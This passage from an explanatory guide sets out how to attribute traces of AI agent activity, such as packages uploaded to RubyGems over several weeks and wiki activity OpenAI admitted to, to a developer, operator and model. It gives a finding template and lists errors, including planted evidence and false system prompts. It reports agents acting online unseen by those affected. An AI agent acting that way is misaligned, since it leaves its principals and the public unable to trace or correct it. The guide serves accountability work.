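The investigator should keep each row separate. OpenAI's admission about the wiki makes OpenAI a more likely source of other similar activity, but other agents were using the internet during the same months.

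### A template for a written finding

A written finding should show which judgements its conclusion depends on. The example below covers RubyGems as of 15 September 2026. Its percentages are illustrative judgements based on the published evidence, not figures from Kitts and colleagues.

| Part of the finding | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that depends on the answer | Which company should search its records and help RubyGems |
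| Traces | What they are, their dates, and when someone copied them | Packages uploaded from 5 May to 18 June, with the date and hash of the copy examined |
| Developer | Name and probability | OpenAI, about 95% |
| Host | Name and probability | Not established |
| Operator | Name and probability | OpenAI, about 85% |
| Model | Name and probability | Not identified |
| Checkpoint | Name and probability | Not identified |
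| Strongest rival | The best explanation that remains | A customer's agents doing similar research with an OpenAI model |
| Base rate | The figure used and where it came from | A judgement, because there was no reliable count of such groups of agents |
| Signals | The ratio for each, the rival it applies to, and whether anyone measured it | Targets and methods strong; names weaker; AI authorship no help in choosing a developer |
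| Shared causes | Which signals may depend on each other | Hundreds of names count as one signal; targets and methods depend on the wiki finding |
| Provider's answer | What it confirmed, which records it searched and for which dates | Investigating; nothing confirmed about RubyGems |
| Next test | The evidence most likely to change the conclusion | A search of OpenAI's logs for exact package names |

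The finding should also have a version date, so that anyone who revises it can add new evidence without implying that the first investigator knew about it.

### Errors that would overturn the finding

Some mistakes would only lower a probability by a few points. Others would require the investigator to withdraw the finding or name someone else:

- **The dates are wrong.** If the traces are older than the suspected model, that model can't have produced them. A clock error of a few hours can also match the wrong session in a provider's logs.
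- **The true source wasn't on the list.** A new version, a derivative or a private model may fit the evidence better than every candidate the investigator tested.
- **The match was to the harness.** If other models leave the same trace in that harness, the evidence no longer supports the named model, though it may still identify the product.
- **Several signals came from one source.** If a false system prompt explains both the agent's name and its accounts, the investigator has to replace two ratios with one.
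- **Someone planted the decisive evidence.** The investigator should remove everything that person could have created or altered, then repeat the calculation with what is left.
- **The provider confirmed something else.** An admission about one incident, model or date does not cover another, even if the two look alike.
- **A reference case was wrong.** If the wiki agents had not been OpenAI's, the links from Data USA and the Australian institute to those agents might still hold, but they would lead to a different company.

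Other people are more likely to find these errors if they can examine the evidence. Von Arx et al. and Cable et al. both released their data and invited others to analyse it. When privacy or security prevents publication, a second investigator with access to the original records can repeat the work, preferably without first seeing which company the first investigator identified.
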